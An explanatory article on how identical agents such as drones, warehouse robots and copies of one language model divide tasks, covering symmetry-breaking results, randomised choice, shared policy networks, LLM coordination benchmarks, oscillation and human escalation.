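# Time limits, human escalation and explanation in learned task allocation among identical agents

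## Task allocation among identical agents: the basic terms

Task allocation is the problem of deciding which member of a team does which job. It arises when several warehouse robots could fetch the same shelf, when many satellites pass over the same users, or when several copies of one language model work on the same code. Often nobody assigns the jobs, and each agent (a robot, a drone, a running copy of a model) chooses a task by applying a rule to what it observes. This rule is usually called an allocation policy, and designers increasingly train it instead of writing it by hand.

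Identical agents can have trouble dividing tasks among themselves. Two robots that run the same policy on the same information may both set off for the same shelf, both turn back, and both set off again, or each may wait for the other. Engineers can limit how long this can continue, or pass the decision to a human operator, who then needs an explanation of the trade-offs between the options.

### The allocation problem

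The simplest version has N agents, K tasks and a number vᵢⱼ for every pairing, which is the value of having agent i do task j. An assignment is a table of ones and zeros in which xᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i gets task j and 0 if it does not. The best assignment has the largest total:

V(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

*Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Satellite Assignment Problems* (Holder, Jaques and Mesbahi, 2024) adds the usual constraints that every agent gets exactly one task and no task goes to more than one agent. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026), which tests teams of language models, scores its task-allocation game with the same sum. Ten agents and ten tasks allow 3,628,800 assignments. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best one quickly without trying them all, if someone supplies the values.

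A designer may care about something other than the total. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, minimise the makespan, the number of time steps until the last robot reaches its goal. Their illustration shows that the right task for one robot depends on what the other would have to do instead. Robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both robots are nearer to G than to H, and robot 1 is the closer of the two to G. But if robot 1 takes G, robot 2 needs 8 steps to reach H. If robot 2 takes G and robot 1 takes H, the team finishes in 5 steps, and the combined distance falls from 11 steps to 9.

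A central allocator handles this easily by collecting all the values, solving the problem once and sending each agent its task. But every agent must be able to reach the allocator, and the team has no plan if it fails. Alternatively, each agent can choose for itself. Holder and colleagues report that when each agent learns from the reward for its own tasks, many agents typically pick the most valuable tasks at once, even where only one of them can do the job.

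Self-interested choice can also hurt a team without any collision. In a small test by Holder and colleagues, three agents face three tasks over ten steps, and agent 1's choice determines the task values in the next step. If each agent takes the task worth most to it at the start, the team earns 9 in the first step and 3.2 in each later one, for a total of 37.8. If each agent accepts a task worth 2, the team earns 6 in every step, for a total of 60. Two standard learning methods settled on the first pattern.

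Some methods fall between central allocation and fully independent choice. Holder and colleagues let each agent learn how much a task is worth to it in the long run, then feed those estimates into an assignment procedure. Once the agents have shared their values, each can run the procedure itself, or they can bid against one another as in an auction. In a simulation with 324 satellites and 450 tasks, this eliminated duplicate assignments. Sinishaw and colleagues needed even less communication. They used copies of two Gemma 4 language models, which exchanged one ranking of the goals and then settled each conflict separately. On 100 maps, the robots took 13.74 and 13.78 steps on average with the two models, compared with 13.17 for the best possible assignment and 16.11 when each robot headed for the nearest goal. However, each copy had a label identifying the robot it was answering for, so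 the agents were not completely identical.

### Two drones and two sites

For example, two search drones of the same model are on one launch pad, with full batteries and the same policy. A missing hiker may be at an east site or a west site, which are equally far away. Searching a site is worth 10 to the team, and a second drone at the same site adds nothing. Nobody has assigned either drone a site.

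| | Drone 2 goes east | Drone 2 goes west |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone 1 goes east** | 10 | 20 |
| **Drone 1 goes west** | 20 | 10 |

Two of the four outcomes tie at the maximum value of 20. A central allocator could pick either and announce it. Drones that choose separately must each choose their part of the same plan, and knowing that the maximum is 20 does not help them do so.

In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) use almost the same set-up, with two robots and two charging bays, and argue that identical robots choosing at the same moment will pick the same bay. They link this problem to news reports of driverless cars from a single company blocking one another at narrow intersections and in parking lots. Adding a third site would give the drones a different kind of problem, since two drones cannot cover three sites at once and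 someone has to decide which site waits.

### Learned policies and one shared network

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The *state* is the condition of the world at a given moment, here the drones' positions, their battery charge and which sites still need a search. The *action* is what a drone does next: fly east, fly west or wait. After each action, the drone receives a *reward*, a number such as 10 for the first search of a site. An *episode* is one run from launch to the end of the mission. A drone rarely has access to the full state, so its policy uses an *observation*, the information its sensors and radio supply.

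Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a doctoral thesis on warehouse robots, gives the standard formula:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a site's reward of 10 counts as 8.1 if it comes at the third step and about 3.5 if it comes at the eleventh. Training therefore already penalises hesitation, and the designer sets the size of the penalty by choosing γ.

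The policy is usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Designers commonly use parameter sharing, in which every drone runs a copy of the same network. The number of parameters then stays the same as the fleet grows, whereas training a separate network for each drone would increase it. The shared network also learns from every drone's experience, so twenty drones flying a thousand episodes give it twenty thousand individual flights to learn from.

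The designer gives up variety, because the same observation now produces the same action in every drone, or at least the same odds for each action. Designers often add each drone's index number to its observation so that the network can learn different behaviour for each drone. This can work, though a single network may lack the capacity to hold many distinct strategies.

A team of copies of one language model is similar. The model's parameters correspond to the drones' shared network, and each copy's role label corresponds to a drone's index number. Yuan, Fang and colleagues write in *Theory of Scene* (2026) that teams of language-model agents are typically several instances of one model. They model all agents as running a single policy and differing only in a public role, such as Leader or Follower. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) calls a workflow homogeneous when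 its agents share one underlying model and differ only in their instructions, tools and position in the workflow.

Designers can train a drone network on the allocation task itself, so that it learns from collisions during training. The comparison with language-model copies is limited because their parameters are generally fixed before they meet their teammates. As Yuan and colleagues point out, this rules out methods that break symmetry through training.

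In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes setting 16 copies of Claude to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. No agent coordinated the work. Each copy chose its own next task, usually the most obvious one, and claimed it by writing a small lock file. If two copies claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to choose another.

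This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to pick from. Then the copies moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is effectively one giant task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes, so running sixteen copies didn't help. Carlini solved this with a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with an established compiler and only the rest with the new one, so that the copies had different bugs to work on. The lock files had worked as intended by stopping two copies from claiming the same task, but they couldn't help when there was only one task to claim. This is one engineer's account of one project, not a controlled comparison.

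### When agents are interchangeable

Agents are interchangeable when they have the same abilities and the same policy, so that swapping two of them changes nothing that matters. The first condition is easier to define. *MASkillBlender* (2026), a paper on teams of humanoid robots, uses a homogeneous Markov game, a multi-agent learning problem in which every agent has the same set of possible local states and the same set of actions. Agents in such a game can still be in different states at any given moment.

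Drones with equal abilities may not be interchangeable when their batteries hold different charges. Suppose one drone has 90% of its charge and the other 30%, and the west site is now farther away and takes 60% of a full charge to search, while the east site takes 20%. If the fuller drone goes west and the other goes east, the team earns 20. If they swap, the drone with less charge can't finish searching the west site, and the team earns 10. The drones still have equal abilities because recharging would remove the difference between them.

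The satellites in Holder and colleagues' simulation come to differ in the same way. All start with one unit of power, spend 0.2 each time they serve a task within range, and regain 0.1 when they charge. After four tasks in a row, a satellite has 0.2 left. One more task will empty it, and it will then earn nothing for the rest of the episode. A neighbour of identical design that has been charging still has a full unit.

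Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a stricter test. They relabel the agents, moving their states, actions and observations with the labels, and compare the value of a policy before and after. The relabelling is a symmetry if the values simply move with the labels for every policy the agents could run, and any agents it exchanges then belong to the same structural type. The result does not depend on the starting state. The two drones are of one type even with unequal batteries, because the charge levels move with the labels. They are interchangeable at the current moment only if the swap also leaves the current situation unchanged, with the same charge, position and information on both sides.

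Agents can share a goal without being identical. Wang and Lawry show that agents can receive a common reward and still be of different types. The drones, for example, would be of different types if only one of them carried a thermal camera.

Interchangeable agents may still need to behave differently. Theorists call agents weakly homogeneous if they can swap policies without changing the result, and strongly homogeneous if the best plan also has them all following the same policy. Two drones that must lift one heavy load together may well be strongly homogeneous. Two drones with two sites to search are only weakly homogeneous, since the best plan sends them in different directions. A network shared by all the agents, with no index number to tell them apart, suits the first case but is a poor match for the second.

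### Deadlock, livelock and oscillation

Müller defines a deadlock as a state in which a set of processes waits endlessly for resources that other processes in the same state hold exclusively. The thesis adopts four necessary conditions that Edward Coffman and colleagues set out in 1971: the agents need exclusive use of resources, they keep what they have while waiting for more, nobody can take it from them, and the waiting forms a circle. Two drones meet all four conditions if each sits on the landing pad that the other needs and will not leave until its next pad is free. Because all four are necessary, removing any one of them prevents the deadlock.

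In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress. Müller gives the example of two warehouse machines that approach the same shelf, detect a possible collision, and both repeatedly back off to let the other through. Oscillation means that a pattern recurs. It is a form of livelock when it prevents progress, but a livelock need not oscillate, because agents can keep making avoidance manoeuvres without returning to an earlier position. The pattern can also recur in the coordination rules rather than in the agents' movement. For example, a controller may clear one deadlock by reversing who waits for whom, which creates a second deadlock, and then bring back the first when it clears the second.

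Even a single agent can oscillate between servers. *Learning Task Allocation via Multi-level Policy Gradient Algorithm with Dynamic Learning Rate* (Abdallah and Lesser, 2005) describes an agent that sends every incoming task to whichever server looks best. That server becomes overloaded and looks worse, so the agent switches to another, which becomes overloaded in turn.

A *stall* is any state in which a task stays undone because every agent that could do it is waiting. A deadlock, in Müller's sense, is a stall in which the agents wait in a circle, each needing something the next one holds. In another common stall, two drones hover over the pad, each waiting for the other to choose first. This is not a deadlock, because neither drone holds anything the other needs, and it is hardly a livelock, because neither is doing anything. An alarm that sounds when a drone stops moving will catch a stall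 but miss a livelock, in which the drones keep moving until their batteries run out.

### People in, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, distinguish three ways a person can relate to it. With a human *in* the loop, the system takes each action only after a person approves it. This suits separate decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a trajectory. A human *on* the loop receives status updates and gives guidance while the system acts independently. This makes more sense when human decisions would come too slowly or not every action needs approval. With the human *out* of the loop, the system acts independently, perhaps after some initial instructions, which Hobbs and Li consider appropriate where regular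 communication with an operator is impossible.

One mission can combine all of these. The drones might avoid trees on their own, fly their routes while an operator watches, and wait on the pad until the operator approves which drones go east and which go west. Escalation means passing a decision from the agents to a person. A transfer-of-control strategy is a plan that sets in advance who holds a decision, for how long, and who gets it next.

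The labels describe a system's design, and they can become untrue when the operator has too much work. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report on armed robots defined on-the-loop weapons as those whose operator can override the robot's actions, but it counted some of them as effectively out of the loop because the supervision was so limited. The same can happen to a team of search drones. Suppose an operator needs 15 seconds to judge a proposal and each drone sends one proposal a minute. Two drones would take up 30 seconds of the operator's time each minute. Twenty would require five minutes of judging every minute, so an operator who still approves everything on time cannot be reading most of the proposals.

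## Why identical agents choose alike

The argument that two identical search drones will fly to the same site rests on four assumptions:

1. Both drones run the same policy.
2. Both receive the same observation.
3. They choose at the same moment, so neither can react to the other's choice.
4. The policy contains no randomness, so a given observation always produces the same action.

Two drones that apply the same rule to the same input get the same output, so they choose the same site. If the mission requires them to separate, this is a collision, which here means that two agents have picked the same task.

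Trying again doesn't help. Suppose the policy is to fly to the first unsearched site on the list and switch to the other site after a collision. Both drones fly east, register the collision, switch, and collide again in the west. Remembering every earlier collision doesn't help either, because the drones' memories matched before the collision and the collision adds the same entry to both.

The observations only have to match from each agent's own point of view. Two robots at opposite ends of a corridor receive the same input if each one's camera shows an otherwise empty corridor with a robot at the far end. If each robot also receives its map coordinates, the inputs differ, and a policy could use the difference, for example by letting the robot at the northern end go first.

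### Angluin's result

The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved a general version of this in 1980, for networks of identical processors that exchange messages. She studied leader election, in which exactly one processor must end up as leader and all the others as non-leaders.

James Aspnes, in the lecture notes *Leader election*, gives the proof as an induction over rounds. All the processors start in the same state and run the same program. If their states match at the start of a round, they send the same messages, so they receive the same messages and compute the same new state. When one processor declares itself leader, the others do too. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, describe Angluin's example of a ring of four processors. Processors on opposite sides of the ring are always in the same state, so the program either produces two leaders or never finishes.

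Communication alone is therefore not enough to make identical agents choose differently. Two drones can exchange any number of messages, but if both send "I'll take east" at the same moment, both also receive it, and neither learns anything that sets it apart. Better radio links don't change this. Another set of lecture notes, also titled *Leader Election*, includes among its symmetric cases a network in which every processor is linked to every other.

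The same result applies to dividing tasks. If identical drones without randomness could always divide two sites between them, they could also always elect a leader by choosing whichever drone took the eastern site. Since they can't always elect a leader, they can't always divide the sites either.

Real machines are never perfectly synchronised, and Aspnes proves only that the symmetry persists in at least one synchronised run. One drone's message may arrive a few milliseconds early and break the tie by chance. Engineers can also order the claims deliberately. The version-control system in Carlini's compiler project did this by accepting one copy's lock file and making the other copy choose again.

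### What random choice can achieve

The drones can also share a policy that gives probabilities, with each drone making its own random draw. If each goes east with probability p, they separate with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2, when p is 1/2. With the values used earlier, where two searched sites earn 20 and one earns 10, the team then averages 15.

Yuan and colleagues prove the limit for any number of agents. Suppose N agents each draw one of K tasks from the same distribution. Two agents pick the same task with probability Σₖ pₖ², where pₖ is the probability of task k. That sum is smallest, at 1/K, when every task is equally likely, and equal probabilities are also the best choice for larger teams. To find the chance that everyone picks a different task, imagine the agents drawing one after another. The first can draw anything. The second avoids the first agent's task with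 probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both earlier tasks with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on:

P(all different) ≤ (1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

For five agents and five tasks, this is 4/5 × 3/5 × 2/5 × 1/5 = 24/625, or about 3.8%.

| Agents | Tasks | Best chance that all choose differently |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 20 | 58% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.04% |

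The limit depends only on N and K, so a better model or shared prompt cannot raise it while the agents still draw from the same distribution. Having more tasks than agents raises it a great deal.

The formula is strict because it counts even one overlap as failure. If five agents each pick one of five tasks at random, with equal probability, they cover about 3.4 tasks on average. If a duplicate choice wastes only the extra agent's effort, the team still gets roughly two thirds of the value. If agents that pick the same task all fail, the average drops to about 2 tasks.

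Agents can also draw again after a collision. Itai and Rodeh show that processors that know the size of their ring can elect a leader this way, though no fixed deadline guarantees success. Aspnes explains that if the coin flips always worked by some deadline, a programmer could write one sequence of flips into the program in advance, producing the deterministic method that Angluin showed to be impossible.

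Sharing a distribution helps when a task needs every agent at once, because the agents can put all the probability on that task and meet there every time. Randomness that helps them separate in other cases would send them to different tasks when they need to work on the same one.

### The price of one shared network

The same limit applies to networks that agents share during reinforcement learning. In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) calculate how much reward the team loses as a result in a one-turn game. An even number of agents, n, each choose 0 or 1. The team receives a reward of 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse, and nothing otherwise.

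Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time. Agents that share one policy, with no index to tell them apart, all choose 0 with the same probability θ. Their expected reward is

J(θ) = 2 × θⁿᐟ² × (1 − θ)ⁿᐟ²

The best θ is 1/2, which gives a reward of 2/2ⁿ. This is 1/2 for two agents, 1/8 for four and 1/512 for ten, so the reward shrinks exponentially as the team grows. More training can't raise it, because this is already the best policy the agents can share.

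The size of the loss is partly due to the choice of game. The reward depends on which agents are in which half, but if the agents are interchangeable, any even split should earn it. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of choices for ten agents, 252 are even splits, so coin-flipping would then succeed about 25% of the time instead of 0.2%. The steep decline occurs again when every agent needs its own task, as the table above shows for ten agents and ten tasks.

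Kuba and colleagues avoid the problem of identical agents choosing alike by giving each agent its own parameters and updating the agents one after another. This loses the efficiency of parameter sharing, which could be kept by giving each agent an index number as input instead.

### Tests with copies of a language model

In September 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested the symmetry argument on language models with DivvyBench, an environment that reduces coordination to choosing a target. An episode counts as a success only if two agents take all eight targets within ten steps. The targets are balls on a table, areas for drones to survey or places in a home to search. Both agents see all the targets, choose at the same time and can't send messages.

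The task has three settings with different rules for taking a target. In the Competitive setting, an agent gets a target by selecting it alone, and if both agents select it, neither gets it. Two agents that divide the work perfectly finish in four steps, while one agent alone would need eight. In the Cooperative setting, both agents must select the same target in the same step. The Mixed setting has four targets that follow each of these rules.

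The first tests used the table of balls and varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. At temperature 0 the model always picks its most likely continuation, which comes close to the fourth assumption. No Competitive episode succeeded at this setting. Both agents went for the same obvious ball, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again. Labelling one agent Leader and the other Follower made no difference, because neither label was tied to particular balls. At a higher temperature the agents sometimes chose different balls, but they became worse at meeting on Cooperative targets.

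A more sophisticated agent predicts its teammate's choice and responds to it, which researchers call theory of mind. This can fail when the teammate is identical. Suppose red is the most obvious ball and blue the next. The Leader and the Follower each expect the other to take red, so both reach for blue. Both predictions are wrong, and the agents collide. In the experiments, agents predicted their teammate's target correctly more than 90% of the time when they had to converge, but only about 30% of the time when they had to divide the targets. Seeing the teammate's earlier choices did not improve predictions in the Competitive case.

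Yuan and colleagues propose an alternative they call Theory of Scene. Each agent first works out whether the targets are already divided between the roles. It then works out whether each target needs all the agents together, only one agent, or a sequence of stages. Finally, it puts the targets in an order that its teammate can also reconstruct, such as the order on the list, and takes its role's share. In one Mixed episode, both agents started with the red ball, the first that needed two agents. Once only single-agent balls were left, they split the list by role.

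The main comparison used copies of Qwen3.5-35B, all with Leader and Follower labels and a temperature of 0.7, over 150 episodes per setting:

| Method | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the scene alone | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Predict the teammate | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

Prediction helped in the Competitive setting despite its poor accuracy, because the agents only had to end up on different targets and could do so by accident. It made them less successful where they had to meet.

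Other tests relaxed the assumptions one at a time. When one agent acted on the scene alone and the other used prediction, Competitive success was 97.3%, higher than when both used the same method. Reversing the list for one agent while both used the same method had a similar effect. For agents acting on the scene alone, it raised Competitive success from 40.7% to 94.7%, but Cooperative success fell from 96.7% to zero. These results fit the symmetry argument, since both differences between the agents helped them divide the targets.

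The Theory of Scene prompt behind the 99.6% result included the principle for dividing the work, since it instructed each agent to take its share "by role" from an ordered list. The result is therefore evidence that a short general rule is enough for copies of a model to coordinate, but not that they would invent one. However, the wording does not fully explain the result, because agents that received the same guidance but still acted on predictions reached 88.7% in the Competitive setting and only 68.7% in the Cooperative one. DivvyBench is also much simpler than a real mission, with no travel times or hidden targets, and the models ran with their extended reasoning switched off.

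### When an index or a role solves the problem

Engineers can make the drones choose different tasks by numbering them, as long as every drone follows the same rule for turning numbers into tasks. Under the rule "the lowest number takes the first site in alphabetical order", drone 1 goes east and drone 2 goes west without exchanging messages. The second assumption no longer holds, because each drone's input now includes a different number.

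Yuan and colleagues measured the labels' effect by changing only the labels, keeping the Theory of Scene instructions the same and the temperature at 0. With identical descriptions, the agents completed 0.7% of Competitive episodes, or one in 150. With the labels A0 and A1 they completed 92.7%, and with Leader and Follower 100%. Since labels had not helped without a rule either, the agents needed both. Raising the temperature never brought success without labels above 12.7%.

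A rule can also fail when the agents apply it to different lists. Suppose drone 1 takes the first unsearched site and drone 2 takes the second, and site A has just been finished. Drone 1 knows this and goes to B. Drone 2 hasn't heard, so it still has A at the top of its list and also goes to B. Agents can sometimes fix a mismatch by rebuilding a common order, and in the reversed-list test many sorted the targets by name. In that test, Theory of Scene stayed at 99.3% in the Competitive setting but fell to 93.3% in the Cooperative setting and 83.3% in the Mixed one.

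The agents must also recognise when to divide the work. When Yuan and colleagues removed the step in which agents work out what each target requires, success in the Mixed setting fell from 99.3% to 18%. A fixed rule also does not account for changes in the agents themselves, such as a drone's falling battery charge.

With a learned policy, nobody needs to write the rule down. Drones that train together with index numbers can learn that the team gets more reward when number 1 goes east and number 2 goes west. Every copy of the trained network then contains that mapping. But the opposite mapping would have earned the same reward, and another training run might produce it.

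### Agents that have never agreed on a convention

Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work with an unfamiliar partner without prior communication or further training. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested it on small games with several leading language models. Some of the models chose one action at a time, while others wrote a program in advance that could play either side.

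In one game close to the two-drone problem, two players start at opposite ends of a tunnel and must swap places, but the middle is wide enough for only one. If both try to enter it, neither moves. The game is based on a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through.

Programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 always solved the tunnel when one program controlled both players. When the researchers paired programs that the model had written in separate runs, two of the three pairs failed. If one program sends the left player first and the other sends the right player first, both players advance or both wait, depending on which program plays which side. Across five models, the failure rate rose from 7% when a program was paired with itself to 20% when it was paired with another program by the same model. Three pairs per model is a small sample, but the example shows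 that programs written by the same model can follow different conventions.

Models that chose their actions turn by turn did much better in the tunnel. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast never failed in 50 attempts, and two copies of GPT-5.2 failed once. The copies had different roles, their output was partly random, and they could try again after a blocked move, so the strict symmetry argument did not apply to them. The GPT-5.2 pairs were slow, though, losing 8.9 points on average in a game that deducts a point per turn, compared with 5 for the best programs.

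Identical agents can fail to coordinate even when each knows the other is a copy and could choose whatever feels natural, expecting the other to do the same. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to name it. A correct guess earns the team 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light for free, but the players have never agreed which animal the light stands for. She can also pay 5 to remove the wall between them, which guarantees a total of 5. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall about 75% of the time. When told that its partner was an identical instance, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light carried no information.

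Stronger models did not reliably choose better. With more reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it 74% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol went only from 6% to 11%. More reasoning lowered the smaller GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.2 to 0.9, as its answers more often relied on a convention that did not exist.

Hayler and colleagues also tested giving all agents the same written principle, which was to avoid any convention or division of roles that could just as well be reversed. With this principle, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast both removed the wall every time in the animal game. It is poor advice for identical agents that have to divide tasks, because every way of dividing them could be reversed. In a game where two players must cross a fragile bridge one at a time, the principle greatly improved Grok 4.1 Fast's average score by preventing collapses, but the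 model's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, as each player waited for the other to step onto the bridge.

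## Oscillation: agents that keep switching tasks

Identical agents that all correct a bad choice in the same way may swing from one bad allocation to another indefinitely. Outdated information can cause the same swings even when the agents' choices are partly random. Noisy estimates can also keep a single drone turning back and forth.

### Reacting at the same moment

Suppose 100 identical robots share two tasks, A and B, which need 50 robots each. 60 robots are on A and 40 are on B, so moving ten robots from A to B would give a perfect allocation. Every robot can detect which task has too many workers, and the policy is to leave that task for the other one. All 60 robots on A leave, so B now has 100. At the next step all 100 leave B for A, and the whole team keeps switching back and forth forever.

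A little randomness prevents this. Ten of the 60 robots on A should move, so each leaves with probability 1/6. The expected split is then 50/50. The number that leave has a standard deviation of about 3, so the team usually ends up between 47/53 and 53/47 and can make a smaller correction at the next step. However, the robots need to know the size of the surplus to calculate this probability, and often a robot can tell only that its task is overcrowded.

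Dornhaus, Lynch and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Stabilizing Task Allocation In Spite of Noise*, study this harder case, using ants as their model. Each ant receives one of two signals about a task, "lack" or "overload", and the signal becomes unreliable when the number of workers is close to the number needed. The obvious rule is to join a task that lacks workers and leave one that has too many. Suppose a task needs a quarter of the ants and none are working on it. If all the ants update together, they all join, then all leave, and almost certainly keep switching for a number of steps that grows exponentially with colony size. If one ant updates at a time, the same rule works reasonably well, because each ant's signal already reflects the earlier moves.

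Language models can reason about what happened in earlier rounds, but copies of one model may reason alike. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested this with the minority game, in which an odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides. Players on the less crowded side gain a point and the rest lose one. Eleven copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with the same prompt and a record of the last three rounds, lost an average of 0.40 points per round, which means that nearly eight of the eleven chose the same side in a typical round. Flipping coins would have lost them about 0.25, and the best possible split, five against six, loses 0.09. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did about as well as coin-flipping.

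Chong and colleagues also gave each agent a private random number, in groups that mixed the two models. This made the Pro agents' choices less alike in two of the three group compositions where the researchers could measure it, but few choices followed the number. The experiment was a pilot with one to three runs per setting, it measured crowding rather than regular alternation, and its players were rivals rather than teammates.

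Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, found crowding among three or four language-model agents that shared a limited resource. Demand exceeded capacity 53.8% of the time with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones. Agents requesting units at random, with a probability that matched average demand to capacity, would have exceeded capacity between 26% and 31% of the time. Mori and Johnson attribute such failures to similar reasoning about a shared history. But the scoring may explain part of the result, because an agent that held back scored only if the others overloaded the resource. When three agents share one unit and all request it with the same probability, no agent gains by changing its own probability only if that probability is 1/2, which causes an overload half the time. The larger models overloaded the resource more often than that, though their runs differed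 in other ways too.

### Acting on old information

The 1/6 rule works only if the robots have a current count. Suppose the count arrives one step late. After the first step the split is 50/50, but the robots still see 60/40. Each of the 50 robots on A therefore leaves with probability 1/6, and the split becomes about 42/58. At the next step the robots see 50/50 and nobody moves, although B now has eight robots too many. The robots then correct this surplus twice, because the count they see after the first correction still shows it.

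The table shows the expected numbers of robots on A and B. In the last two columns, the count is one step old. In the last column, the robots also respond at a quarter of the strength, so each robot on A initially leaves with probability 1/24.

| Step | Everyone leaves | Only the surplus leaves, current count | Only the surplus leaves, old count | Quarter-strength response, old count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
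| 0 | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| 1 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 58/42 |
| 2 | 100/0 | 50/50 | 42/58 | 55/45 |
| 3 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 42/58 | 53/47 |
| 4 | 100/0 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 52/48 |
| 5 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 57/43 | 51/49 |

With the full response and an old count, the swings shrink slowly, from 10 robots to 8.3, then 7.1, then 6.3. Random variation in a real team would keep starting new swings.

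The same thing happens in queues. *Efficiency through disinformation* analyses two servers whose clients all join whichever queue was shorter in the latest available report. Clients arrive twice as fast as one server can handle them, so the queue they join grows by one client per unit of time while the other shrinks by one. When the queues become equal, clients keep joining the same one until a report of the change reaches them. If reports arrive five units late, the difference grows to ten clients before new arrivals switch queues. It takes another five units to disappear, then grows in the other direction. A full cycle lasts four times the delay, here 20 units, regardless of the number of clients.

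Even a very short delay can matter in a fast enough system. *PSP* (2026), a paper on data networks, describes oscillation when congestion reports are only microseconds or tens of microseconds old. *Randomized Routing to Remote Queues* (2025) describes hospitals that announce waiting times averaged over the past few hours, which may cause waits to oscillate across a region's emergency departments. The policy it studies divides most customers among stations roughly in proportion to capacity and sends only a small extra share to the shortest queue.

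Errors are less harmful when agents make different ones. *Asymptotically Optimal Load Balancing in Large-scale Heterogeneous Systems with Multiple Dispatchers* (2020) considers several dispatchers that send jobs to a pool of servers. If they all know which queue is shortest, they all send their jobs there. If each relies on its own outdated estimate, they may believe different queues are shortest and spread the jobs out. In the 100-robot example, the late count is harmful because every robot receives the same one.

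### Small changes in estimated value

A single drone can oscillate if a planner keeps recalculating its assignment from noisy measurements. Engineers who work on drone assignment call this *churning*. Suppose a drone can fly to an east site worth 10 or an equally distant west site worth 9.8. Every minute the planner makes a new estimate of each value, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The west site looks better about 39% of the time, so nearly half of all replannings change the drone's destination, although the sites themselves haven't changed. The team would lose only 0.2 by choosing the west site, but a drone that keeps turning round may reach neither site for a long time.

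Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*, simulated two drones and three targets with noisy scores. One drone kept turning from target to target and settled only near the end of the mission, on a target that was not its best option. The planner guaranteed that no two drones would get the same target, but this did not stop the assignments from changing. Bertuccelli and colleagues also suggest that constant reassignment could lead human operators to make more errors, though they did not test this.

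To stop the switching, they add a bonus to the score of any target that a drone already has. This builds on a 2004 method by Alighanbari, Bertuccelli and How, which instead subtracted a penalty for changing the assignment. With the bonus, the simulated drones switched a few times at the start and then settled on the best assignment. These were small demonstrations, and the paper calls its results preliminary.

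In the two-site example, a bonus of 2 lowers the chance that noise will turn an eastbound drone around from 39% to less than 0.1% at each replanning. But if the west site's value really does rise to 11.5, the drone keeps flying east until an estimate happens to exaggerate the improvement, which takes about four replannings on average. With perfect measurements it would never turn, because the improvement of 1.5 is smaller than the bonus. A bonus can also keep a drone committed to a first choice that was poor from the start.

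### Learning to switch

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), in *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, found that agents can learn to switch endlessly without any rule telling them to. Their experiment used a game called the Battle of the Exes, in which two agents start on opposite sides of a field, each equally far from a larger and a smaller reward. An agent collects a reward by reaching it, but if the other agent is also close to that reward, both get nothing. The game resembles the problem of two drones and two sites, except that the sites have different values and each agent earns its own reward.

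In one version, each agent chooses a reward before it moves and cannot change course. In the other, it can turn round at any time until one of the agents reaches a reward. Each agent learned separately using Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Its inputs were the outcome of the previous episode and, in the version with free movement, how far each agent was towards either reward. The researchers trained 100 pairs for 10,000 episodes, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. All actions were random at first, and the share of random actions fell steadily until episode 8,500.

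When the agents could turn round, they learned to delay the decision by switching direction indefinitely. Episodes became longer and longer, so the researchers had to set a maximum length and decide what reward an unfinished episode should earn.

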